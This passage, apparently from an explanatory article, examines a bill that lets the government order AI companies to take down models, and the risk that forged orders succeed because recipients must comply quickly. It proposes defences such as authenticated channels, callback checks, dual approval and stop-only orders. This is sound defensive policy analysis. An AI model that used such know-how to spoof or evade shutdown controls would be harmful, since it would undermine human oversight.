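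The bill's text does not specify how a company should verify that an emergency order is genuine, and companies would have little time to check. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and Axios reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 in June. A convincing fake order in the department's name might therefore succeed because the recipient is supposed to obey first, which is also why the false radio signals stopped Polish trains.

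The government could protect its orders the same way as the ward's stop commands, and the company could confirm each order by calling a number agreed in advance. Two officials could approve each order, provided developers and hospitals can already stop their own systems. The orders should not be able to restart anything, so that an intruder who took over the channel could not put a dangerous model back into service.
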